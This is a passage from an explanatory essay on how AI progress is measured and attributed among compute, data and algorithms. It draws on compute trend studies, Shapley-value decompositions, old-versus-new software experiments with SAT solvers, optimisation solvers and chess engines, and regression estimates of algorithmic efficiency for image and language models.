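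This is suggestive, but the test raises many false alarms. On simulated data in which progress never sped up, it reported a speed-up 38 percent of the time on average. Someone who thought a speed-up as likely as not, and that the test never misses a real one, should be only about 72 percent confident after a positive result. The date is also a little puzzling, because the first reasoning models, the obvious explanation for a speed-up, did not appear until September 2024. One possible explanation is that the year before the estimated break was slow. GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, scores only 0.17 higher, and a flat stretch like that would make the estimated date earlier. METR's data also suggest a real change, with a possible shift in 2024 from doubling every seven months to every four.

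There may have been a second speed-up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of the acceleration in AECI, a measure of benchmark performance for Anthropic's models. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. Because the estimate concerns one company and covers about a year, it is weaker evidence of a general change than the break in 2024.

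A capability index can rise smoothly while scores on particular tests jump. Suppose capability rises by the usual 0.55 units in a year, taking a model from just below a benchmark's difficulty to just above it. The model's score would rise from 30 to 70 percent on a benchmark with slope 3, and from 6 to 94 percent on one with slope 10. People who follow the second benchmark would correctly report a breakthrough, even though the index rose at its usual rate. The index also averages over persistent weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues noted in early 2026, for example, that leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

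### The record of training compute

Compute is easier to define than capability, but its growth rate still depends on which systems are counted. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI compared the largest training runs since AlexNet. They found that compute had grown 300,000-fold by AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.5 months (Carey 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends*). A 2019 addendum extended the record back to 1959 and reported a doubling time of about two years before 2012, close to the rate at which chips were improving. At that pace, compute would have grown only about sixfold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

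Cheaper chips alone could not have sustained the new rate. *On AI and Compute*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Carey's point that the amount of compute a dollar buys was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly. At those rates, cheaper compute explains at most a 24-fold increase, and the rest must have come mainly from higher spending. Growth that depends on higher spending has to slow down when developers can't afford to spend more. Eight more years at the same rate would have multiplied the compute used in the largest run by roughly 180 million.

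*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, examined 123 milestone systems and found slower growth than OpenAI had. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. The paper also distinguished a group of very large models that began to appear in late 2015. These used 10 to 100 times more compute than other systems of the time, but their compute doubled only about every 10 months. The difference from OpenAI's figure comes mostly from the choice of systems, since OpenAI's trend line ended at AlphaGo Zero, an exceptionally large training run for 2017, which made the line steeper. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that compute for leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year, which again means doubling about every five or six months.

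The break in the training compute trend, between 2010 and 2012, coincides with the break in ImageNet results. The possible break in general capability in 2024 has no matching break in training compute, which Epoch AI estimates has grown at a roughly steady pace since 2010. But reasoning models also use a great deal of compute while they answer, which records of training compute don't include.

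## How a gain is divided among compute, data and algorithms

After 2012, AI performance, training compute and the number of new methods grew together. To work out how much compute and methods each contributed to performance, researchers have to estimate results that nobody observed, such as how well a language model from 2012 would have done with the computing power of 2023. They also need a common unit, since there is no obvious way to compare five more points on an exam with a slightly lower loss. They usually convert both gains into training compute.

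### Improvements measured in compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses the benefit of a new technique as an equivalent increase in training compute. If a model trained with compute $C$ using the new technique reaches a certain score, and the old technique would need an estimated $C'$ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Because Toolformer scored higher than GPT-3 instead of matching it, the gain was more than 20.

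A compute-equivalent gain holds only for the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT's training on human examples and preferences improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but gave no gain on many other language benchmarks. On some tasks the gain has no finite value. A one-layer perceptron, for example, cannot learn "exclusive or" however long it trains, so no increase in compute would let it match a two-layer network.

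The gain may also depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define it as a function, $f(C)$. If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute $C$, the new method reaches it with $C/f(C)$. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives two simple cases in which the gain is a factor of 2 at $10^{15}$ FLOP. At $10^{25}$ FLOP, it is still 2 in the first case but 1,000 in the second.

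On a chart of performance against the logarithm of compute, $f$ is the horizontal distance between the old method's line and the new one's. A constant $f$ means that the lines are parallel, and a growing $f$ means that the new line is steeper. A scaling law shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is $aC^{-\alpha}$ for the old method and $bC^{-\beta}$ for the new one. The two methods perform equally well when

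$$aC^{-\alpha} = b\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\beta$ is 0.06, the gain grows as the sixth root of compute, or tenfold for every millionfold increase. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers also grows with compute.

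A new method can even be worse than the old one on small runs, which makes $f$ less than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, point out that ordinary algorithms behave this way too. A program that needs $1{,}000n$ steps is slower than one that needs $n^2$ steps until the problem size $n$ reaches 1,000. People with small computers would be right to prefer the $n^2$ program and might never find out that the other is faster on large problems.

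Effective compute combines the two sources of progress in one number. Epoch AI defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, so a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP with a fivefold gain has an effective compute of $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. This is straightforward when the gain is the same at every scale. With the exponents 0.05 and 0.06, however, the gain grows with scale, and a run ten times larger has $10^{0.06/0.05}$, or about 16, times the effective compute. The extra factor of 1.6 should not be counted as algorithmic progress, because both runs use the same algorithms.

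### What compute does not explain

Most estimates do count the excess that way, because they measure algorithmic progress as a residual, whatever is left after subtracting the effect of compute. Ho and colleagues, who put many benchmarks on one capability scale, use the equation

$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

where $F$ is a model's training compute, $k$ is how strongly capability responds to compute, and $b$ is everything else. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, developers can reach the same capability with $e^{\Delta b/k}$ times less compute. The equation assumes that $k$ stays fixed, which is the parallel-lines case. Progress that makes the line steeper would change $k$ itself, and Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test for that.

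The division depends heavily on $k$. Suppose capability rises by 0.6 in a year while compute grows fourfold. If $k$ is 0.2, compute accounts for $0.2 \times \ln 4$, or 0.28, and the remaining 0.32 corresponds to a fivefold gain in efficiency. If $k$ is 0.15, the same figures give nearly a fourteenfold gain. It is hard to estimate $k$ from historical data because the models with the newest methods usually also had the most compute. Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing larger and smaller models within the same family, such as Meta's Llama 2, whose members share one training recipe.

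Economists have used the same procedure since the 1950s. Robert Solow took the growth of American output, subtracted what extra capital and labour could explain, and attributed the rest to technical change. Moses Abramovitz, who had done a similar calculation shortly before, called the remainder a "measure of our ignorance". Solow could take his weights from national accounts because, in a competitive economy, wages and profits roughly reflect how much a little more labour or capital would add to output. AI researchers have no market price from which to infer $k$.

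AI's residual includes several things that few people would call algorithms, the largest of which is probably better data. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured how much less data and how many fewer parameters newer models needed to reach a given loss. They say they could not tell whether newer models needed less data because the text was better or because the models learned more from the same text.

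Distillation enters the residual because the student's FLOP count leaves out the teacher's. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute. Counting only the student's compute gives a gain of more than thirtyfold, but training both models took 3 percent more compute than training BERT alone. Distillation therefore doesn't let anyone reach a new level of capability with less compute overall, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate.

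A residual based on training compute likewise omits the compute that a model uses while answering. In one case that Davidson and colleagues examined, a second program rated 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem and submitted the best. This improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but each answer took 200 times as much compute to produce. The residual also includes estimation errors. If an outsider's estimate of a model's training compute is half the true figure, the model will seem twice as efficient as it is.

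Tuning to benchmarks is harder to detect, and the best evidence for it comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They gave 56 models two popular tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). At equal pre-training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. They then trained every model on the same practice material, which for MMLU was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and tested it again. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference was small and statistically insignificant. The gap between older models with the practice material and older models without it resembled the original gap.

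The newer models had probably just been trained more on those kinds of question. That is still an improvement, because people want models that can answer questions, and it didn't involve copying the test itself. But it is much narrower than a 19-point lead at equal compute suggests. The largest of the 56 models had 70 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the progress of the biggest commercial models came from such training.

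### Averaging over the order of changes

Even a perfect measurement of every input would leave the problem of dividing the credit. Suppose a developer can combine an old or a new method with an old or a new amount of compute, and gets these accuracies:

| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 60% | 70% |
| New method | 68% | 84% |

The total gain is 24 points. If the developer adds the compute first, accuracy rises from 60 to 70, and the new method then raises it to 84, so compute is credited with 10 points and the method with 14. If the developer adds the method first, the method is credited with 8 points and compute with 16. The order alone determines which one appears to be the main cause.

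The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a coalition's winnings, averages each cause's contribution over all the orders. Compute gets $(10+16)/2 = 13$ points and the method gets $(14+8)/2 = 11$. Compute alone adds 10 points and the method alone adds 8, and the Shapley value equally splits the other 6, which appear only when the developer has both. It is the only rule that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, such as that the shares must add up to the whole gain and that two causes that always make the same difference must get the same share. But nothing in the table shows that an equal split of the 6 points is the true one.

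Erdil and Besiroglu applied the rule to three causes of progress in image recognition (compute, data and algorithms), which gives six orders to average over. When they switched from measuring progress in percentage points to log-odds, a scale that gives more weight to gains close to 100 percent, the shares hardly changed. The same is true of the table above, where compute's share is 54 percent on either scale.

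A more serious difficulty is that researchers usually have only two of the four entries in such a table, the old method with old compute and the new method with new compute. They have to run the other two combinations or predict the results from a fitted formula. Erdil and Besiroglu used a formula, so the accuracy of their shares depends on how well it predicts the performance of models that nobody built.

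### Why shares of multipliers need logarithms

Gains in compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply each other. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extrapolated their trend from 2014 to 2023 and estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. Training compute grew about a millionfold, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew by a factor of about 22 billion.

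If that growth is divided up by subtraction, starting from 1, the split depends on which factor is counted first. If compute comes first, it raises the total to a million, and algorithms then add nearly 22 billion, or more than 99.99 percent of the gain. If algorithms come first, they raise the total to only 22,000, and compute gets almost all the credit. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, doesn't help, because it would give each factor about half, as it would for almost any two large multipliers.

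Logarithms solve the problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

$$\log_{10}(22{,}000) + \log_{10}(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 4.3 + 6 = 10.3$$

The order no longer matters, and compute's share is 6/10.3, or 58 percent. The paper gives "slightly under two-thirds", which is a little high on these rounded figures. Logarithmic shares also give a fairer idea of individual inventions. A sevenfold gain, roughly what the paper estimates for the transformer, is about 20 percent of a 20,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, even though 7 is tiny beside 20,000, because five such gains multiplied together would nearly equal the total.

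That last step assumes that the effects of separate improvements multiply, and they often don't. Gundlach and colleagues found that removing several modern components from a transformer together did much less damage than their separate effects predicted. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work worse than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits. Swapping out components one at a time therefore tends to overstate how much each one contributes.

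### Inputs that need each other

Economists call two inputs complements when more of one makes extra units of the other more valuable. Compute and method are complements in the table of accuracies, since the extra compute adds 10 points with the old method and 16 with the new one. Without the extra compute, the developer would have lost 16 of the 24 points gained, or 67 percent. Without the new method, it would have lost 14 points, or 58 percent. Both percentages are correct, even though they add up to 125.

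If a new method and more compute produce a gain only when combined, a test that removes one input at a time credits each with the whole gain. The Shapley value would give them half each. But if someone counts the chips and the money to run them as separate causes, both necessary, the method's share falls from a half to a third, even though the technology is the same.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the rule. Erdil and Besiroglu used their formula to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a fixed accuracy was falling. It halved about every eight months for 60 percent accuracy and every three weeks for 88 percent. Old methods could reach 60 percent with fairly little compute, but would have needed enormous amounts to reach 88 percent, if they could reach it at all. Gundlach and colleagues show that changing the older method used for comparison can change the measured progress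 from rapid to none. So even with better data, no one could say what share of progress was due to algorithms without first specifying a rule, a target and a starting point.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses elasticities instead of shares. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. Elasticities can answer narrower questions without dividing a past gain among compute, data and algorithms. However, an elasticity describes only the present mix of inputs, and it can fall if researchers run short of something else, such as good data or compute for experiments.

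Policy questions are also usually narrower. Forethought considers a legal limit on the size of training runs, which better algorithms would gradually undermine. If much of the measured progress in algorithms came from methods that help mainly in large runs, the limit would slow that progress too and stay effective for longer than the usual estimates imply. A regulator considering such a limit needs to know how much the extra compute adds once the new method exists, which is 16 points in the table. The Shapley value of 13 is the average of that figure and the effect of compute without the new method.

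## Experiments that run old and new software on the same machines

Where old programs and old computers survive, researchers can sometimes test the missing combinations of method and compute instead of predicting their results from a formula. They run old and new software on both an old computer and a new one, using the same set of problems, and compare the four results. This design suits programs that need no training, so most of the evidence comes from logic, optimisation and chess.

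### Logic solvers from two decades

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran the fullest version of the experiment. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for a way of making each variable true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. Fichte and colleagues took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and gave each of them 15 minutes per problem on a 1999 PC and on a 2019 machine. These are the numbers they solved out of 200:

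| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, solved by at least one | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, solved by at least one | 124 | 198 |

The "challenge" compared new solvers on the old computer with old solvers on the new one. The new solvers solved 94 problems on average and the old ones 80, but both groups reached 124 when counting every problem solved by at least one solver in the group. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

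The other two results complicate this. On average, the new computer alone adds 27 solved problems and the new solvers alone add 41, but together they add 138, so about half the gain requires both. This could happen even if the new solvers made no special use of new hardware, because a problem counts as solved only if the solver finishes within the time limit. Suppose better software and better hardware each make solving ten times faster, and a problem would take an old solver on the old computer 50 times the limit. Either improvement alone would cut that to five times the limit, while both together would cut it to half the limit.

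The individual solvers give better evidence that software and hardware depend on each other. MapleSAT, which won the 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, just four more than Grasp, a solver from 1996. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation for this, but they suspect that tuning for modern hardware was part of it. Twenty years of better hardware let Grasp solve only three more problems, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93.

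The result also depends on which old solvers are tested. All three in the experiment learned from dead ends by recording a new constraint whenever the search ran into a contradiction. Satz, a 1998 solver without this technique, solved only nine problems on the 2019 computer. If all the old solvers had been like Satz, software would have looked far more important. Fichte and colleagues could also test only old solvers that still ran. One leading solver from the period would not run on any recent version of Linux, and its developers did not reply to a request for the source code.

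### Problems the old programs could not finish

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) studied programs that find the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest way to run an energy system. In linear programming, all the constraints and costs are simple sums. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder.

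Current solvers would not run on a computer from 2001, so one of the four combinations was impossible. The team instead measured hardware separately, using solver code that had not changed in twenty years. Slides by Koch and colleagues give its average time as 1,146 seconds on a Pentium III and 56 seconds on a modern processor, which was therefore about 20 times faster. With all its cores busy, the modern processor was only about 10 times faster. The team then ran the best old and new solvers on the modern machine. The new ones were about 9 times faster on linear problems and 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones.

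Multiplying by the hardware gain gives total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 58 percent of the first and 43 percent of the second. But this assumes that the new solvers would have had the same lead on the old computer. Nobody could test that combination, and MapleSAT's poor performance on old hardware is a reason to doubt the assumption.

A larger problem is that the factor of 50 covers only the problems that an old solver could finish within a day. No old solver could finish 149 of the 240 problems in the main benchmark, even on the modern computer, though the new solvers typically needed 104 seconds. If each unfinished problem is assumed to take exactly the time limit, the average speed-up on the benchmark is 37 with a limit of one hour and 335 with a limit of 24 hours. If each is counted as ten times the 24-hour limit, the average is 1,647.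 Koch and colleagues sensibly refuse to combine the solved and unsolved groups, and regard the newly solvable problems as the greater achievement.

Choices of this kind help explain why published figures differ so much. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites an estimate that software alone made mixed-integer solvers 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015. That is about 76 percent a year, compared with 22 percent in Koch's study. Solvers may really have improved faster in the 1990s, but an earlier study that Koch and colleagues review found that the 2007 version of one leading solver was on average only 68 times faster than the 1991 version. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes another record, in which solver speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, and notes that the head of a solver company designed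 the test.

Hardware and software do not always reinforce each other. Most new methods for mixed-integer problems reduce the number of branches a solver must search, while new processors mainly allow it to search more at once. In 2020 none of the leading solvers used graphics chips, which are best at dense tables of numbers, because the tables in these problems consist mostly of zeros. Solvers have begun to use these chips for linear programs, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). A method designed for graphics chips might look useless on a computer from 2001 even if it is a real advance in software.

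### Chess programs with more or less time to think

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered a prize for an experiment that would separate better software from software that is merely better suited to big computers. In the first of two matches, the old program runs on hardware from its own era, and the experimenter finds how little compute the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old program needs to keep up. The ratio of the old program's compute to the new program's includes the effect of adapting to bigger computers in the second match, but mostly excludes it in the first.

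In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) tried the second match with two versions of the leading program Stockfish. The 2013 version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version. Over the same years, good processors for home computers became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. If the gains multiply, software contributed five doublings and hardware three, so hardware accounts for 38 percent of the doublings.

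Hippke attributes 30 to 50 percent of the improvement to hardware. Eight times the compute gained the old version 189 Elo points, and the gap between the versions was 379 points on a public rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests. But these gaps seem to compare the two versions on equal hardware. If so, they measure software alone, and the 189 points should be added to them to get the total gain, which would make hardware's share 23 to 33 percent. Some of the software gain also depends on compute. Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions since 2020, and the experiment counts the compute used for playing but not for training that network.

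In a comparison over a longer period, Rebel 6, from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to a current Stockfish on a modern computer, which shows that it was much weaker but not by how much. Running new software on old hardware is easier. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a PC processor from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him. He expects memory to set a harder limit in other fields, since an Atari, for example, could not run a self-driving car.

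Christiano concluded from Hippke's measurements that whether hardware or software contributed more depends on the level of play. To win the 1995 computer championship, a team with modern software would have needed about 50 times less compute than the winner, while a team with modern hardware could have spent over 1,000 times less on compute, so hardware contributed more by that standard. Software looks much more important for reaching the 2015 level, because the old programs barely get there even with extra compute. Neural networks may make the difference greater still. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, Hippke observed that the neural chess program Leela gains slightly more than traditional programs from extra compute and loses more when it has little.

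### How typical these cases are

People run these experiments on problems where software has visibly improved, so the results probably overstate progress in software generally. Grace's 2013 survey of algorithmic progress covered six domains, including SAT, chess, Go and physics simulation, and found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Grace warned that the choice of problems made these estimates optimistic. The estimates for chess and Go were also residuals, meaning the progress left over after subtracting hardware's estimated contribution.

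In 2021, Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson surveyed more than 100 families of algorithms, such as those for sorting or matching strings, rather than a few chosen examples. About half had improved little or not at all since their invention, while 14 percent had improved enormously. Sherry and Thompson compared how the number of steps grows in theory with the size of the problem, so their survey is a weaker guide to progress in practical programs, which often gain from small tricks that don't change that growth rate.

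Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) gave hardware much more credit in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected records for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power explained between 49 and 94 percent of the variation in performance. For chess programs from 1957 to 2019, the figure was 88 percent.

This was a statistical study with no swapping of programs, so it may attribute to compute some of the gains from better software. Still, its estimate of the effect of compute looks reasonable. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute went with 242 more Elo points, and Hippke's 189 points for an eightfold increase are equivalent to about 209 for a tenfold one. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about how much software added, and Stockfish improved unusually fast from 2013 to 2021.

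### Neural networks rebuilt

The experiment works differently for neural networks, because the researcher has to train the old design again. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt the network that LeCun's team had used to read handwritten digits in 1989. The original network had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 images. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images were lost, so he shrank images from a later collection to the same size. His copy misread 4.09 percent of the test digits, compared with 5 percent in 1989.

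Karpathy then applied what researchers had learned in the meantime without making the network bigger. He changed the loss and the procedure for adjusting the weights, shifted the training images by a pixel to create variants, and randomly switched off some units during training so that the network would not simply memorise the examples. Separately, he tried about seven times as many images:

| Error on test digits | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
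|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Modern methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

Modern methods cut the error by about 60 percent, and more data alone cut it by a third. When added to modern methods, the extra data removed only about a fifth of the remaining errors. Their benefits partly overlap here, probably because shifting the images already provides some of the variety that new images would.

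Both improvements required more compute. The modern recipe nearly quadrupled the training time, which would have meant almost 12 days in 1989. The run with more data and old methods processed about 30 times as many images as the original. Karpathy had found that training longer on the small dataset did not help much, so the old network benefited from the extra compute only when it also had more data.

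Karpathy did not train a larger network, so the experiment does not measure how much a larger one would have helped. But he ran out of easy improvements and judged that further large gains would need a bigger model, and therefore a bigger computer. A transformer of about the same size did worse than the 1989 network. He noted that several other modern techniques matter only in much larger networks. Many of the ideas of 2022 would therefore have been of no use to LeCun's team.

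Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much less compute later designs needed to match AlexNet. They retrained image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 and counted the operations each one needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, which meant having the right answer among its first five guesses for 79.1 percent of images. The best design of 2019, EfficientNet, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations on each pass. Over the same period, hardware improving at the rate of Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would have become 11 times more efficient.

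The figure of 44 depends on choices about how the networks were trained and compared. AlexNet had come within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown also used a smoother schedule for reducing the size of training adjustments in every network except AlexNet. This often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient, though it hardly changed their final accuracy. Other choices lowered the figure, since the newer designs were not built to reach AlexNet's modest accuracy with as little compute as possible.

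Gains also look different when measured in money. In a public contest to train a network to a higher accuracy on ImageNet, the cost fell 184-fold in under a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. The number of operations needed to reach that accuracy fell only tenfold in about four years. Much of the saving came from cheaper computing and more efficient use of the chips, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

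The 44-fold gain also leaves out AlexNet itself, because the count begins once a network has reached the target and so excludes the advance that made the target reachable. Hernandez and Brown think such advances are probably the larger part of algorithmic progress. They guess, for example, that DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, might have needed over 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to play Go as well. Nobody has run that experiment. For most abilities of current models, the old software would fail however much compute a laboratory could buy.

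## Statistical studies of published models

Rebuilding old networks is slow and expensive, so most estimates of algorithmic progress rely on published models. Researchers record each model's score, training compute and release date, then fit an equation that predicts the score from compute and date. If newer models outperform older ones that used the same compute, the difference appears in the equation as an effect of release date. The estimate therefore covers all improvement that compute doesn't explain, including better data as well as better methods.

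### Image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted such an equation to 124 models tested on ImageNet. It predicts accuracy $P$, the share of images for which a model's first guess is right:

$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,t + 0.154\ln(\text{compute})$$

$$D = 1.783 + 0.019\,t + 0.063\ln(\text{data})$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since 2012, and compute and data are multiples of what AlexNet used. For AlexNet, $t$ and both logarithms are zero, so the equation gives 0.709 × 0.856, or 61 percent, compared with an actual accuracy of about 63 percent. With the same compute and images, the equation predicts 73 percent for the methods of 2017. The two factors multiply, so each limits how much raising the other can help. With AlexNet's 1.28 million images and the methods of 2012, no amount of compute would have raised the predicted accuracy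 above 86 percent.

In the equation, a year of progress adds 0.159 to $C$, the same as a 2.8-fold increase in compute. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many random resamples of their data. On average, the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 months to 25. Those limits correspond to yearly efficiency gains of roughly tenfold and 40 percent. They found no clear sign that newer methods needed fewer images.

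They then used the equation to divide the credit between pairs of well-known models by Shapley value:

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes roughly 45 percent of the gains in image classification to compute, 45 percent to algorithms and 10 percent to data, but the split depends heavily on which two models are compared. ResNet-50 learned from the same number of images as AlexNet, so none of the improvement between them could be attributed to data. ViT-e and BiT-L used far more images and compute, and algorithms get a smaller share of these later gains. The equation assumes that methods improved at a constant pace, so the smaller share doesn't show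 that researchers were running out of ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu had too few models to test that assumption.

Erdil and Besiroglu's rate of progress is nearly twice as fast as that of Hernandez and Brown, who retrained networks and found that the compute needed halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons for the difference. First, Hernandez and Brown measured progress towards AlexNet's accuracy, an easy target, and easier targets give slower rates. Second, modern software libraries may have helped the retrained old designs too, but such libraries save time rather than operations, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations.

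The estimate is also fragile, because several very different sets of coefficients fitted the 124 models almost equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu had to add assumptions about which values were plausible to keep the fitting procedure from producing absurd ones.

### Language models and their loss

Two years later, Ho and colleagues used the same approach for language. They collected more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 had all the necessary information, and scored them by their loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They started from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and let parameters and data become more effective over time:

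$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{g_N t})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{g_D t})^{\beta}}$$

If $g_N$ is 0.5, a network built a year from now does as well as one built today with 1.65 times as many parameters. Compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the two rates add up to the growth in compute efficiency. The formula omits $E$, the loss of a perfect predictor, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. By this measure, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell about 2.7-fold a year.

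Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a similar halving time, 7.8 months, but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Versions in which progress changed the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ predicted almost as well as the preferred one. It is therefore unclear from the data whether the gains depend on scale.

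The Shapley values attribute a larger share of progress to compute than they do in image recognition. Between pairs of leading models, 60 to 95 percent of the improvement came from larger networks and more training data, and 5 to 40 percent from better algorithms. The algorithmic share was largest between a recurrent network of 2012 and an LSTM of 2016, at 41 percent, and smallest between a transformer of 2018 and GPT-2, at 5 percent. The small share is unsurprising because the latter two models had the same basic design and were released a year apart.

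The step from the 2016 LSTM to the 2018 transformer is more puzzling, because algorithms get only 21 percent of the credit even though the whole design of the network changed. This is probably because the preferred equation uses a model's date and not its design, so it treats the arrival of the transformer as two years of ordinary progress. When Ho and colleagues gave transformers their own term, they obtained the sevenfold gain in efficiency mentioned earlier, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. Epoch AI estimates that the other famous advance of the period, the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of ordinary progress. Even if a smooth trend gives a fair average over a decade, it can misstate the progress made in a particular year.

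### Benchmark scores instead of loss

Loss on Wikipedia is a poor measure of how well a model writes software, and Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023. The *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues used its capability scale to make a newer estimate. It put $k$, the gain in capability from extra compute, at 0.168, and the yearly rise in $b$, the part of capability that compute does not explain, at 0.297. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

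Only 12 models determined $k$, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The first generation implies a rate of 5× a year, the second 4× and the third 20×, and their combined intervals run from 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues could not explain why extra compute had helped the third generation so much less than the other two.

They also estimated $k$ from every model whose compute was known. This gave 2.7× a year for the most capable models, which is probably too low, since compute and methods improved together. Adding the release date to the regression, which is also reasonable, raised the estimate about sevenfold, to 20× a year.

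Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a much simpler method. Scher chose a score on an index of ten benchmarks and, starting with the first model to reach it, tracked the record for the least training compute used to reach that score. Scher took the slope of that record as the rate of progress, and repeated this for scores from 5 to 65 points, using models released between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the scores with better data was 57× a year.

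This measures catching up, as Scher points out, and catching up should be easier than being first. Followers know that the result is possible, may know roughly how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Scher includes distilled models for this reason. Including them makes sense when estimating how soon a small laboratory could match today's best model, but not when estimating how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing. Ho and colleagues left them out.

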